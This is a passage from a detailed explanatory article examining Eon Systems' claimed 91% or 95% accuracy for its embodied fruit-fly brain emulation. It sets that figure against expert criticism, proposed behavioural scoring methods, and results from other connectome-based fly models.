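A score of 91% or 95% could not have come from the video either. The video shows three changes of behavior: the fly stops walking to groom, goes back to walking, and stops again to eat. Scoring each change as right or wrong could only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A score that rounds to 91% needs at least 11 changes, and one that rounds to 95% needs at least 19.

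Some descriptions of the fly also overstate what the brain model does. On the March 6 copy of its homepage, Eon Systems claims "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning." Eon's technical post, published four days later, conflicts with both claims. In December, Nexithon Technologies wrote that none of the fly's motion is a recording. The leg movements in fact come from recordings of real flies.

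### Why the brain model's score does not carry over

Most of the 164 predictions in the 2024 tests come from the activation screen, in which researchers switched on cell types directly. But in the video, signals enter the brain through the senses, as far as Eon's description shows. Most of the screen's correct predictions were also that a cell type does not move the proboscis, which doesn't help predict when a fly will turn, stop or clean itself.

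Two of the behaviors in the video, eating and antennal grooming, have counterparts in the 2024 tests. In those tests, the researchers checked whether a signal reached the right output neuron. They did not check how long a fly eats, when it stops grooming or what it does if it is both dusty and hungry. The 164 predictions include no score for walking, steering or finding food.

A moving animal also makes one choice after another, and each choice changes what it senses next. Even if the brain model made the right choice 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get ten choices in a row right only 60% of the time (0.95^10), or 39% if its accuracy were 91%. Real errors would not be independent, because a fly that turns the wrong way may correct itself when the taste of food gets weaker, or may wander off and never taste the food again. Only running the simulation many times would show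 which happens more often.

The rest of the system can also make the brain model look better or worse than it is. If the program turned the fly too sharply for a given amount of activity in its steering neurons, the fly would walk in circles even with a perfect brain model. It could still walk well with a poor brain model, because the controller generates the steps and needs only a command to go forward.

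The most charitable reading of Andregg's sentence is that the embodied fly contains the 2024 brain model and would therefore produce the same results on the same 164 questions. That is probably close to true if Eon left the brain model unchanged, but it would be the same test as before, with a body added to display the result.

### Would a short script produce the same video?

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston makes the main objection in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. He argues that the body model already has controllers for walking, grooming and feeding, so almost any signal that triggers the right one at the right time will make the model behave like a fly. He suggests replacing the entire connectome with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. He expects the video would look much the same.

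The script would need at least one more rule, because the fly in the video follows taste cues to the banana. That rule could be a single line that turns the fly toward the side where the taste is stronger, much as NeuroMechFly's developers did with odors. Zeleznikow-Johnston includes one of their videos, made without a connectome, and calls the behavior remarkably similar to that of Eon's fly. Nobody seems to have built his exact script and shown viewers both versions, but the existing videos make his prediction plausible.

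Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research on brain emulation, goes further and argues that the body model turns noisy or badly timed signals into normal steps, so even a random generator or a model of another animal's brain could appear to behave like a fly. This argument is convincing for the leg movements but less so for the whole sequence, because a fly that received random commands would groom at odd moments and usually miss the banana.

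Carboncopies Foundation also points out that the arena may be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment: groom when dusty, follow the trail when there is one, and eat on reaching the food. In such an arena, correct choices would show little about the brain model, because it would never have to choose between two reasonable actions.

Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts that the brain model may be producing meaningful activity but says that the demonstration cannot show whether it is. To find out, researchers would have to put the virtual fly in situations where the script and the brain model would produce different behavior.

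The 2024 paper suggests several. The three-rule script would make the fly eat food that contained both sugar and a bitter substance, whereas in the brain model bitter taste suppresses the motor neuron for feeding. A programmer could add a rule for this well-known effect, but nobody could have written one for the Ir94e taste neurons until the brain model predicted what they do.

Switching off neurons is an even clearer test. Shiu and colleagues used their model to predict which cell types a thirsty fly needs in order to respond to water, and the predictions were right for nine of 11. A script can't be used this way because it has no neurons to switch off. The brain model's real achievements are predictions like these, and Eon's video includes none of them.

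Aurelia Song, whom Eon Systems lists as a co-founder, defended the result in an online discussion. She described the fly as a partial upload, in which the brain model controls the body roughly as a person controls a video-game character. She finds it impressive that the system works at all, because a simulation with such simple neurons might have produced nothing like animal behavior. She takes its success as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate.

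Her argument works well for the brain model, because activity from the sugar neurons could easily have died out or spread everywhere. It works less well for the embodied fly, whose controllers would have produced fly-like steps whatever the brain model did.

### How experts and Eon responded

Neuroscientists mostly complained that Eon had made a very large claim and published too little to check it. In Robert Hart's article for The Verge, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said the first posts had obscured critical details. He found the later technical post helpful but not enough to validate the claims. He had expected a report with enough information about the software, code and simulated environments for other scientists to reproduce the work.

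Alexander Bates, the Harvard researcher who asked for clearly defined measures, told Hart that Eon had "under-delivered" and pointed out that "the fly does not fly". He understood why a company raising money might use strong language, but did not consider "real uploaded animal" a credible description.

Aran Nayebi, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the brain model as well as the body. He said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain, because the model has the connections between cells but lacks details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths. That is slightly too harsh, since the model includes rough substitutes for both.

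The angriest response came from Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who hopes that people will eventually be able to upload their minds. In a statement on X that March, he accused Eon of misleading the public and inexperienced investors, and of claiming credit for something fly researchers may still be years or decades from achieving. He wrote that they mainly lack a catalog of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically. He expects that a real upload will one day come with a video much like Eon's, but that the 100,000-odd neurons in the simulation will be active in the way a real fly's would be during the same behavior.

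Song replied that she respects Hayworth but that he had judged a one-line social-media post as if it were a scientific paper. That is a fair point about tone, but Andregg's thread included a percentage, and readers are entitled to ask what it measures, whether it appears in a journal or on X.

Eon's technical post is much more cautious than the announcement. Eon wrote that the embodied fly is best understood as "a research platform and a demonstration platform", and that reproducing a broad range of behavior will probably require more learning, better links to the body and more recordings of neural activity. The post includes most of the critics' technical points in some form. Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that few people will read those caveats, while millions saw the claim that Eon had uploaded a fly. He writes that no fly neuroscientist would have objected if Eon had instead announced the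 first closed loop between a connectome-based brain model and a simulated body.

In his main reply, Andregg told Hart that there are "different levels" of upload and that the fly is a "minimum viable product", the startup term for a first version with just enough features to be useful. He also said that his group considers the fly conscious in a limited sense, though no accuracy score could settle whether it is.

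Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that if a model built on a connectome counts as a partial upload, the 2024 brain model was one before Eon gave it a body. By that standard, so is every other model that uses anatomical wiring, and the word "upload" no longer distinguishes an upload from a simulation. Andregg's idea of levels also makes the missing calculation more important, because if uploads can be more or less complete, a percentage is useful only when people know what 0% and 100% would be.

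Both Eon's critics and a report co-authored by Shiu, now Eon's head of emulation, use these terms in the stricter sense. That report, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), defines the goal of whole-brain emulation as a model that matches a brain's "internal causal dynamics" at a chosen level of detail. A simulated fly that walks to a banana meets that definition only if its brain activity also resembles a real fly's.

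### How one team compared a simulated fly with real flies

Researchers can measure how closely a simulated fly moves like a living one. The best example comes from a virtual fly that Eon did not use. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a body with 67 parts and 102 axes of movement in MuJoCo, the physics engine that Eon also uses. They controlled it with artificial neural networks rather than a connectome, training one network to walk and another to fly by rewarding them for copying real flies.

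For walking, the researchers filmed groups of female flies from above at 150 frames a second, and software tracked 13 points on each fly, including the tips of all six legs. This produced about 16,000 short recordings totaling 80 minutes. They trained the network on about 13,000 of these and kept 3,200 for testing. In the test, the network had to make the simulated fly follow the paths of flies that were not in its training data, and the researchers measured how far the simulated fly's position and direction differed from the real fly's at each moment.

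| | Walking | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings used for training | About 13,000 | 216 |
| Recordings used for testing | 3,200 | 56 |
| Median error in position | 0.4 cm, as printed | 0.25 mm |
| Median error in direction | 4° | Less than 5° |

The position error for walking, 0.4 cm, is probably a misprint. The model fly is about 0.3 cm long, and a fly walking at 1.5 cm per second covers about 0.45 cm in 0.3 seconds, the average length of the recordings. An error of 0.4 cm would mean that the simulated fly hardly followed the path, yet the researchers describe the tracking as accurate. An error of 0.4 mm would make more sense.

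Vaxenburg and colleagues then compared the model's walking with that of real flies. Like real flies, the model always kept at least three feet on the ground and kept more down at lower speeds, with an average of 3.1 at 4 cm per second and 3.9 at 1 cm per second. The researchers also measured the timing of each leg's forward swing relative to that of the left foreleg, and found good agreement with real flies. When the model turned, it took shorter steps on the inside of the turn and longer ones on the outside, as real flies do. But unlike real flies, it adjusted the steps of its front legs more in left turns than in right turns.

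The flight test includes an even better check, because the researchers used the recorded wing angles only for evaluation after training. During training, the network was rewarded for matching the path and angle of the body. The model's wing movements were still similar to those of real flies, which suggests that the simulated physics is reasonably good. However, real flies changed their wingbeat frequency by up to 40 Hz during maneuvers, while the model changed its own by at most about 10 Hz. The recordings came from a larger species with a slower wingbeat, *Drosophila hydei*, so the team did not attempt a precise numerical comparison.

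Vaxenburg and colleagues give errors in units of distance and angle and list the differences they found, rather than combining these results into an overall accuracy figure. A reader can therefore tell that the model coordinates its legs well and varies its wingbeat less well, which a figure such as "91% accurate" would not show.

At every step of their test, the researchers gave the network the real fly's next position, and the network only had to compute how to move the body there. The test therefore measures how well the virtual fly carries out a movement but not how a fly decides where to go, which is an important limitation for evaluating a brain model. Roman Vaxenburg says in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* that the network is "like a little brain that controls the fly's movements", but its job is closer to that of the nerve cord, a comparison the researchers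 also make.

The result also supports Zeleznikow-Johnston's argument. A virtual fly can walk and fly much like a real one without any of a fly's wiring, so realistic movement is not evidence that a connectome is controlling the virtual fly.

In two other tasks, the team trained the model to use its simulated eyes to fly over bumps and through a winding trench. They compared its height and speed with targets they had set, not with the flight of real insects. Carboncopies Foundation draws the same distinction in its criticism of Eon, saying that completing a task, such as reaching food, is a normal goal for a robot, but an emulation has to do it the way the animal does.

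### What a behavioral score would need

Scoring Eon's fly would first require recordings of living flies in similar conditions, including the food, the arena and the amount of dust. The score could only compare the virtual fly with flies in general because, as Hart notes, the system combines data from several animals.

The next requirement is a measure of distance, a number that grows as the simulated behavior becomes less like a real fly's. Vaxenburg and colleagues could compare positions moment by moment because they gave the model a real fly's path to follow. Eon's fly generates its own path, and even two real flies in the same arena would take different paths. Researchers would have to compare overall patterns instead, such as the range of walking speeds, how often and how sharply the flies turn, and how long they wait before grooming.

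Different measurements would also test different parts of the system:

| Measurement | What it would mainly test |
|---|---|
| Timing of each leg's swing | The walking controller |
| Sharpness of turns near food | The hand-set link between steering neurons and legs, and the brain model |
| Delay between getting dusty and grooming | The rule for dust, the brain model and the threshold for starting to groom |
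| Choice between grooming and eating when the fly could do either | The brain model, unless the program gives one of them priority |
| Response to sugar mixed with a bitter substance | The brain model |
| Change in behavior after switching off one type of neuron | The brain model |

A high average across the whole table could come mostly from the walking controller, so the last three rows are the relevant ones for judging the connectome.

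Turning a distance into a percentage requires two reference points. One is how much two groups of real flies differ from each other, since no simulation can be expected to do better than that. The other is how far a control, such as the three-rule script, is from real flies. A simple score would then be:

score = (D_control − D_model) / (D_control − D_real)

D_control is the distance from the control to real flies, D_model is the distance from the virtual fly to real flies, and D_real is the distance between two groups of real flies. A score of 0% means the virtual fly is no closer to real flies than the control is, and 100% means it differs from real flies no more than two groups of real flies differ from each other.

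The choice of control can change the result greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D_real is 2, D_model is 5, and the distance for the script is 6. The virtual fly scores (6 − 5)/(6 − 2), or 25%. If the control is instead a motionless fly at a distance of 50, the same virtual fly scores (50 − 5)/(50 − 2), or 94%. The activation screen has a similar problem, since always guessing "no extension" scores 87%.

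One useful control for Eon's fly would keep the neuron for forward speed permanently switched on and ignore the rest of the brain. Another would shuffle the connections between neurons and change nothing else. Researchers would also have to check which signals reach the body, because a shuffled control can mislead, as it did in the food-searching simulation that Muñoz Arias rebuilt.

The score should also come from behaviors that nobody used to adjust the system. Eon has not explained how its team chose the values for the hand-set links between brain and body. If the team adjusted them until the fly reached the banana, reaching the banana does not test the system. A fairer test would keep all the settings fixed and move the food, add an obstacle or offer two foods.

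Mineault gives an example of what can happen otherwise. After researchers released the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, including the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said the fly had trained too heavily on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement.

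Even an excellent behavioral score would not show that the fly is an emulation, because the wrong brain activity can produce the right behavior. Carboncopies Foundation wants success criteria to include brain activity, both during tasks and outside them. One of its examples is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. Zeleznikow-Johnston asks whether Eon's model shows this patch, but Eon has not said.

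Nobody can yet make a complete comparison of this kind. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the field, reports that nobody has recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single cells. It also rates 12 well-known neural simulations on ten biological features, and finds that they are strong on connectivity but have had "limited behavioral validation". Eon's lack of a behavioral test is therefore common in the field, but publishing a percentage for behavior without one is unusual.

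For now, researchers could compare a sample of the model's neurons with those in living flies. Eon Systems suggests using embodied models to predict when particular descending neurons become active and what they do. Biologists could then test those predictions by recording from the same neurons in living flies. A rule-based script could not be tested this way because it has no simulated neurons.

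### Standards that do not yet exist

Eon said in March that it expected to share its framework for the fidelity of emulations "in the medium-term future" and ask for comments. Eon does not appear to have published a draft by early December. The framework could settle much of the argument over the 91% if it stated which behaviors count and how to score them.

Carboncopies Foundation is preparing its own public test and invited Eon to work with it and others on evaluation. It had already discussed how to validate emulations at a 2025 workshop with Shiu and with Janne Lappalainen, who led the work on the visual model that Eon uses. Its *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes a plan to generate artificial brain tissue in a computer, give researchers simulated microscope images and recordings of it, and ask them to reconstruct the circuit. Because the organizers built the tissue, they know exactly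 how it is wired and what it does. They plan to score each reconstruction on its structure, behavior and internal activity.

Carboncopies Foundation's *Challenge Level 1* describes a planned test of whether a method can recover a working circuit from images and recordings. This first level will use a very small number of neurons of only two types, with a single synapse for each connection. Even a perfect result would not show how closely a virtual fly's behavior matches a real fly's. In a copy saved on October 24, 2026, the page was still under construction and the data were not ready, with question marks in place of the number of images and the sample size.

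## How does the figure compare with results from other connectome-based fly models?

The other leading fly models built on wiring diagrams have no overall accuracy figure like 91% or 95%. Their developers report how many neurons prefer light to dark, which neurons make the legs move rhythmically, or how many degrees a simulated fly strays from its course. Some of these models also get much of their performance from training, which can compensate for mistakes in the wiring.

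### A trained model of motion vision

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 64 types of cell that help a fly detect movement. Eon uses this model to produce its virtual fly's visual activity.

The wiring comes from reconstructions of small pieces of the optic lobe, not from FlyWire. The researchers combined these reconstructions and repeated the resulting pattern across a grid of 721 columns, one for each point that the simulated eye sees. The network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but all cells of one type share the same properties and pattern of connections.

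Many real neurons in the early visual system do not spike, so the simulated ones don't either. Each neuron's voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest + input

and each connection has the strength

w = α × sign × number of synapses

The synapse count comes from the wiring diagram, and the sign mostly from genetic evidence about each cell type's transmitter. The scale factor α is unknown, and the model has one for each of the 604 pairs of cell types that connect. Within a pair, ten synapses are therefore always twice as strong as five, but five synapses in another pair could be stronger still. Each cell type also has a resting voltage and a time constant. The model splits the large cell CT1 into two types, which brings the total to 65 types and 604 + 65 + 65 = 734 free parameters. If every neuron could connect to every other with its own strength, there would be about 2.2 billion parameters.

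Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 values by training the network to estimate motion in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion of every point is known. A small second network, the decoder, turned the visual neurons' activity into an estimate. The decoder received only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. Training adjusted both networks for about 250,000 rounds. It used no recordings from flies, so any agreement with real neurons is a prediction rather than a result of fitting.

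### How the researchers measured agreement

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model, which ended up with different parameters, and focused on the ten that estimated motion best. They simulated stimuli that experimenters had shown to flies and compared the models' responses with the results of 26 published studies, one property at a time.

One property is whether a cell responds more strongly to light or to dark. The researchers simulated a bright flash and a dark flash on a gray background and calculated

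index = (peak response to bright − peak response to dark) / (sum of the two)

A positive index means the cell prefers light. Experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the median index across the models had the right sign for all 32. The best single model got 30 right. For their statistical test, the researchers assumed that guessing would get half of them right, whereas always guessing "no extension" scores 87% in the 2024 brain model's activation screen.

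Predicting which direction of motion each cell responds to is a harder test. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges, and each type has four subtypes that respond most strongly to different directions. The researchers moved simulated edges in 12 directions and correlated each model cell's responses with those measured in flies. They did this at six speeds and kept the highest correlation, because a real cell and its simulated counterpart might respond most strongly to different speeds. This is reasonable, but it makes the agreement look somewhat better than if they had chosen one speed in advance. The models also correctly showed no directional preference in the cells that supply input to T4 and T5.

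The researchers also compared the rise and fall of the models' responses to brief flashes with published results. The best group of models matched those results for the main cells that provide input to T4 and T5, except Tm4, whose voltage changed in the wrong direction.

In one control, an untrained network with the real wiring but random parameters predicted light and dark preferences accurately but direction poorly. The 32 out of 32 is therefore mostly due to the wiring and the signs. When the researchers let training choose the signs, the predictions of light and dark preferences got worse. The 2024 brain model is similarly sensitive to the sign of glutamate. Networks that specified which cell types connect, but not which individual cells, also predicted activity poorly.

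A model can estimate motion well without working the way a fly does. In one group of the 50 models, the subtype T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in flies. In a second group it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The groups' average errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) gives an error of 5.77 for a network that always reports no motion, so models with the fly's preference and models with the opposite one were almost equally good at the task. Across all 50 models, however, better performance correlated with more realistic direction tuning, at 0.60.

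To investigate why the method works, Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the two neuron by neuron. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 at 80%, because a densely connected network can solve the task in many ways. Adding rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Fly circuits are sparse, and synapse counts provide rough strengths, so the visual system is a favorable case for this method.

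Some of the model's predictions are about cells nobody had tested, including five types that may respond to moving bright edges. Jakob Macke, one of the paper's senior authors, told The Transmitter that he hopes such models will become accurate enough to plan experiments as well as explain them afterward.

### The fly's compass

Kakaria and de Bivort published the oldest of these models in 2017, before anyone had a connectome of the adult fly's brain, and based its wiring on a catalog of cell types. It simulates the ring of neurons that tracks the direction a fly is facing. Shiu and colleagues took the electrical properties of their model's neurons from it.

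Theorists call this kind of circuit a ring attractor. Neurons with similar preferred directions excite one another and inhibitory neurons suppress the others, so activity gathers in a single patch that can sit anywhere on the ring. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* reports that four cell types were enough to produce this behavior in the simulation.

Kakaria and de Bivort wanted to explain patterns that other researchers had seen in living flies. In those flies, the patch of neural activity follows a visual landmark and persists when the landmark disappears. If there are two landmarks, the patch settles on one and occasionally switches to the other. If a landmark moves, the patch slides or jumps to the new position. The simulation reproduced the main features of this behavior over a wide range of settings. The match was qualitative, so there is no percentage to compare with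 Eon's 95%.

The compass wiring has since passed a stricter test. Liu simulated 155 compass neurons with FlyWire's connections and tried 400 combinations of six unmeasured properties, such as the strength of inhibition. In each run, a cue set the heading and then disappeared. The real wiring held the patch of activity in 42% of the combinations. Two kinds of fully rewired circuit never held it, and circuits with only one group of connections shuffled held it in 5% or 10%.

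But small errors in the map can matter too. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) reports that two reconstructions of the compass can differ about as much as two flies do, and that such differences can break a trained model of the circuit.

### Neurons that stop a walking fly

*Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila* (Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) used the 2024 brain model to study how walking flies stop, rather than feeding or grooming. The researchers already knew of several neurons that stop a walking fly, but not how those neurons override the command to walk.

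In simulations, the researchers activated these neurons together with neurons that promote walking and looked at which walking commands stopped. The review *Connectomes* summarizes two mechanisms that the simulations and experiments revealed. In the first, inhibitory neurons called FG and BB suppress particular walking commands inside the brain. In the second, excitatory neurons called BRK act in the nerve cord and actively stop the legs from stepping. The researchers also traced the inputs to each pathway to predict when a fly would use it, and experiments on living flies confirmed those predictions.

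This is good evidence that the brain model is useful beyond the taste circuit that Shiu's team tuned it on. The model could only help with part of the answer, though, because it covers only the brain and the brake acts in the nerve cord. The study is also not fully independent, since Shiu co-wrote it and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls it a companion to the 2024 paper. The published result is two mechanisms, and nobody has converted it into a percentage.

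### The rhythm of walking

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated the nerve cord, which the 2024 brain model lacks. A central pattern generator is a circuit that turns a steady command into a rhythm. Eon's fly uses a software controller to do this.

The model covers 4,604 neurons involved in moving the front legs of a male fly. It calculates a firing rate for each neuron instead of individual spikes. Each neuron needs a threshold, a gain, a maximum rate and a time constant, which makes 18,416 values that nobody has measured. Pugliese and colleagues drew these values at random from plausible ranges instead of fitting them, ran each experiment many times with new draws, and looked for results that kept appearing.

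In simulation, the researchers activated each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn and scored how regularly the leg motor neurons' activity repeated, from 0 to 1. Only 37 averaged above 0.5. DNg100, which earlier experiments had shown can make even headless flies walk, was among the best. The simulated rhythm also sped up when the researchers drove DNg100 harder. They then tested seven headless flies on a floating ball, and the flies stepped faster when the laser activating DNg100 was at its brightest setting than at its dimmest.

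The more impressive prediction was about DNb08, a cell type whose function nobody had studied. In the simulation, it produced a strong rhythm. When Pugliese and colleagues switched it on with light in ten headless flies, the legs moved rhythmically, but as if the flies were feeling for the ground rather than walking.

To find the source of the rhythm, the researchers deleted simulated neurons one at a time and kept each deletion that left the rhythm intact. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, they ended with the same three neurons. DNg100 excites the first, which excites the second. The second excites the third, which inhibits the other two until its own input fades and the cycle restarts. Silencing either of the two excitatory neurons in the full model stopped the rhythm, but silencing the inhibitory one did not, because other inhibitory neurons could take over. No one has yet tested the three neurons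 in flies.

The simulation also failed to coordinate the left and right legs, and several muscles that a walking fly probably uses stayed inactive or moved without rhythm. Pugliese and colleagues describe their standard for success as "quite permissive". Their experiments do not give a hit rate either, because the team tested two cell types from the top of the list and none of the 455 neurons that scored zero. The activation screen for the 2024 brain model did include such negatives, although they were easy to predict.

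### A brain and nerve cord together

Minnick and colleagues extended the 2024 model's settings to a complete female nervous system with 172,433 simulated cells. They wrote down their success criteria before testing 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, match the animal's behavior and stop working when the researchers rewired the network. Seven met every condition.

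The seven included sugar, bitter taste and two pathways for detecting approaching objects. Every pathway the team tested that supplied at least 2% of an identified neuron's synapses worked at some level of input. One pathway that failed was the last link in the escape jump, which in real flies depends partly on gap junctions. Adding a substitute for these junctions by hand made the link work.

A neuron could pass the test and still produce the wrong behavior. DNa02, one of the neurons Eon uses for steering, passed because activating it on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side. This turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns toward it. The real neuron shortens the steps on its own side. A network that starts out silent can't reproduce this because it has no leg activity to reduce.

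The model's smell system was also far too active. In living flies, 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells respond to an odor. In the simulation, 68% did, and they kept firing after the odor was gone. The researchers attribute this to a group of excitatory neurons that act partly through electrical connections in real flies. Reducing the strength of those neurons' synapses to 15% lowered the typical share to 6.8%. In his version of the 2024 model, Asis also altered excitatory neurons in this part of the brain.

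As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the 2024 brain model against recordings from across a living fly's brain. Judging by the Kenyon cells, the model could do much worse on such a test than it did on feeding.

Minnick's team then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and let it search for 32 odor sources in nine arenas. Across 20 runs of the full set, it reached 95% of them, a figure unrelated to Eon's 95%. The fly reached 18% with rewired connections, and a random walk at the same speed reached about 7%. When the team replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses off, the fly reached only 2% of an arena's sources on average, so its earlier success depended on its senses.

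Muñoz Arias rebuilt this simulation, in which a hand-written rule steers the fly and the connectome mainly supplies a measure of how attractive the odor is. Minnick's team had also tried holding that measure constant, in a smaller test with three sources. The rewired fly reached 0.1 of them on average, but 2.55 when given a fixed value close to the intact network's.

### Controllers that learn to move the body

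Training allows a connectome to control much more of the movement, but makes it harder to tell what the wiring contributes. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the FlyWire map as the fixed core of a neural network that drives Vaxenburg's virtual body. One trained network feeds sensory information into the connectome, another turns the connectome's output into movements, and every neuron has its own trained properties. The system first learned to copy an existing controller and then improved through trial and error.

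The researchers trained three alternatives in the same way and measured how far each fly's direction differed from the target. The numbers below are average errors in degrees:

| Controller | Walking straight, 3 cm/s | Turning fast, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Rewired, same number of connections per neuron | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 11.3 | 125.4 |
| Standard neural network | 7.2 | 13.9 |

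The connectome performed best. Each alternative got its own training, which makes the comparison fairer than one that reuses settings tuned for the real wiring. The comparison is still imperfect because the connectome's connections varied in strength, while those in the rewired and random networks were all equal. But Jin and colleagues report that the connectome also performed best with equal strengths.

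The trained controller also treats glutamate as excitatory. That assumption lowered the 2024 brain model's screen score below what giving the same answer every time would have scored, but the controller still steers well with it. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that the signals inside the network resemble a fly's.

Minnick and colleagues cite a clearer example, in which other researchers connected a worm's neural wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between them. The body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs.

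### The male connectome and its video games

In September 2026, Google and Janelia released the male connectome used for the *Beat Saber* fly, according to TechSpot. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* reports that the map has 166,700 neurons and describes several of the projects.

A developer named Wormuth fed each frame of the shooting game *Doom* into the simulated sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to press the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine-releasing cells as punishment. Another programmer, Jessica Paquette, connected the network to *Super Mario 64*, where Mario hopped around and ran into walls.

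Fly neurons don't naturally correspond to a game's buttons, so developers have to decide which neurons control which buttons. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it and identified two common shortcuts. Some developers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and that controller could learn the game almost regardless of the wiring. Others used training to adjust the connectome itself. Mineault writes that the connectome is "beside the point" in both cases.

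He is more positive about the map itself and the public's interest in it. But neither the *Doom* player nor the Mario player provides a score for how much the simulation behaves like a fly.

### When is a comparison with random wiring fair?

Researchers often show that the real wiring matters by shuffling it and watching the model fail. Liu points out that if modelers keep the same parameter values for the shuffled network, it may fail only because those values do not suit it. A connectome does not specify how excitable the neurons are or how strong each synapse is, so modelers choose those values, often adjusting them until the real wiring works.

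Liu measured this bias by labeling one of two shuffled networks "real" and choosing settings that made that network work. On average, the network labeled "real" outperformed the other in all six kinds of comparison, although neither had the fly's wiring.

In the 2024 paper, Shiu and colleagues tuned the weight per synapse on the real connections, which may have favored those connections over the shuffled ones. With a different weight, sugar might have activated MN9 in more than 1 of the 100 shuffled runs. This is less of a problem for Minnick's study, because its settings came from a different fly's connectome and did not favor either the real or the rewired network.

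For example, Liu rotated the vision model's wiring pattern by 180 degrees. This should barely affect its ability to detect motion, since the rotated network can do the same calculation the other way around, and he confirmed that it could come within about 0.07 of the original's error. But with the original settings, the rotated network did worse than one with scrambled connections in all 50 versions of the model. It still did worse in all five versions he retrained for another 20,000 rounds. *FlyHack* (2026) also examines how far conclusions about this model's mechanism depend on the comparison and on which trained version researchers choose.

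The result of a comparison can reverse depending on which model settings are allowed. In a model of how flies learn about odors, the real output wiring of the Kenyon cells scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version when Liu tuned each separately, but 0.09 lower when he allowed only settings consistent with experiments on real neurons. With the mix of active cells that imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring learned successfully in only 1 of 120 combinations of settings. Liu attributes this to something missing from the model rather than to a flaw in the fly's wiring.

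### Why the scores cannot be ranked

| Model | Fitted parameters | What the researchers measured | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 brain model | 1 | Correct predictions about feeding and grooming circuits | 91% of 164; 95.3% in the activation screen | 86.8% in the screen for always guessing "no extension" |
| Compass (2017) | None trained; tried over a wide range | Match with known patterns of activity | Main patterns reproduced | In Liu's later test, real wiring worked in 42% of settings and full rewiring in none |
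| Vision model | 734 | Preference for light or dark | 32 of 32 cell types | 50% by chance |
| Vision model | 734 | Correlation with measured direction tuning | High for T4 and T5 | Poor with random parameters |
| Halting study | None beyond the 2024 model's | Neurons that stop walking | Two mechanisms confirmed in flies | No overall score |
| Nerve-cord model | None; 18,416 random values | Rhythmic leg movement | Confirmed for one previously unstudied cell type | The same flies with the light off |
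| Brain and nerve cord | None | Known pathways that work | 7 of 15 | Had to fail when rewired |
| Brain and nerve cord in a body | None; two hand-written rules | Odor sources reached | 95% | 18% when rewired |
| Trained connectome controller | Properties of every neuron, plus input and output networks | Error in direction during fast turns | 8.3° | 13.6° when rewired |

A yes-or-no hit rate, as in the activation screen, depends on how common each answer is and ignores the size of an effect.

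A correlation measures how closely two sets of responses rise and fall together. Suppose a real neuron responds to three directions of motion with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is 1, even though every prediction is ten times the real response. If researchers instead scored the model on whether it correctly predicted which responses exceed 5, it would be wrong all three times.

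The difference between a simulated fly's movement and a real fly's is a distance or an angle, and it depends on the body and its controller as well as on the brain model. An error of 8.3 degrees has no natural equivalent in percent. The odor searcher's 95% is a different kind of accuracy, because Minnick's team counted the sources that the virtual fly reached and did not compare its path with a real fly's.

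With the same connectome and settings, the combined brain and nerve cord model scores 95% on finding odors and 47% on the pathway tests, so the score depends heavily on the choice of measure.

Rescaling each score against its control does not make the scores comparable. In the screen, the 2024 brain model got nine more answers right than a constant guess, or 64% of the 14 it could have gained. The vision model made 100% of the possible improvement over a coin toss, and the odor searcher made about 93% of the possible improvement over its rewired version. But these baselines differ, and the tests measured different things about different parts of the fly. A ranking would need at least two models to predict the same responses in the same neurons, and the tests of the 2024 brain model and the vision model have no such neurons in common.
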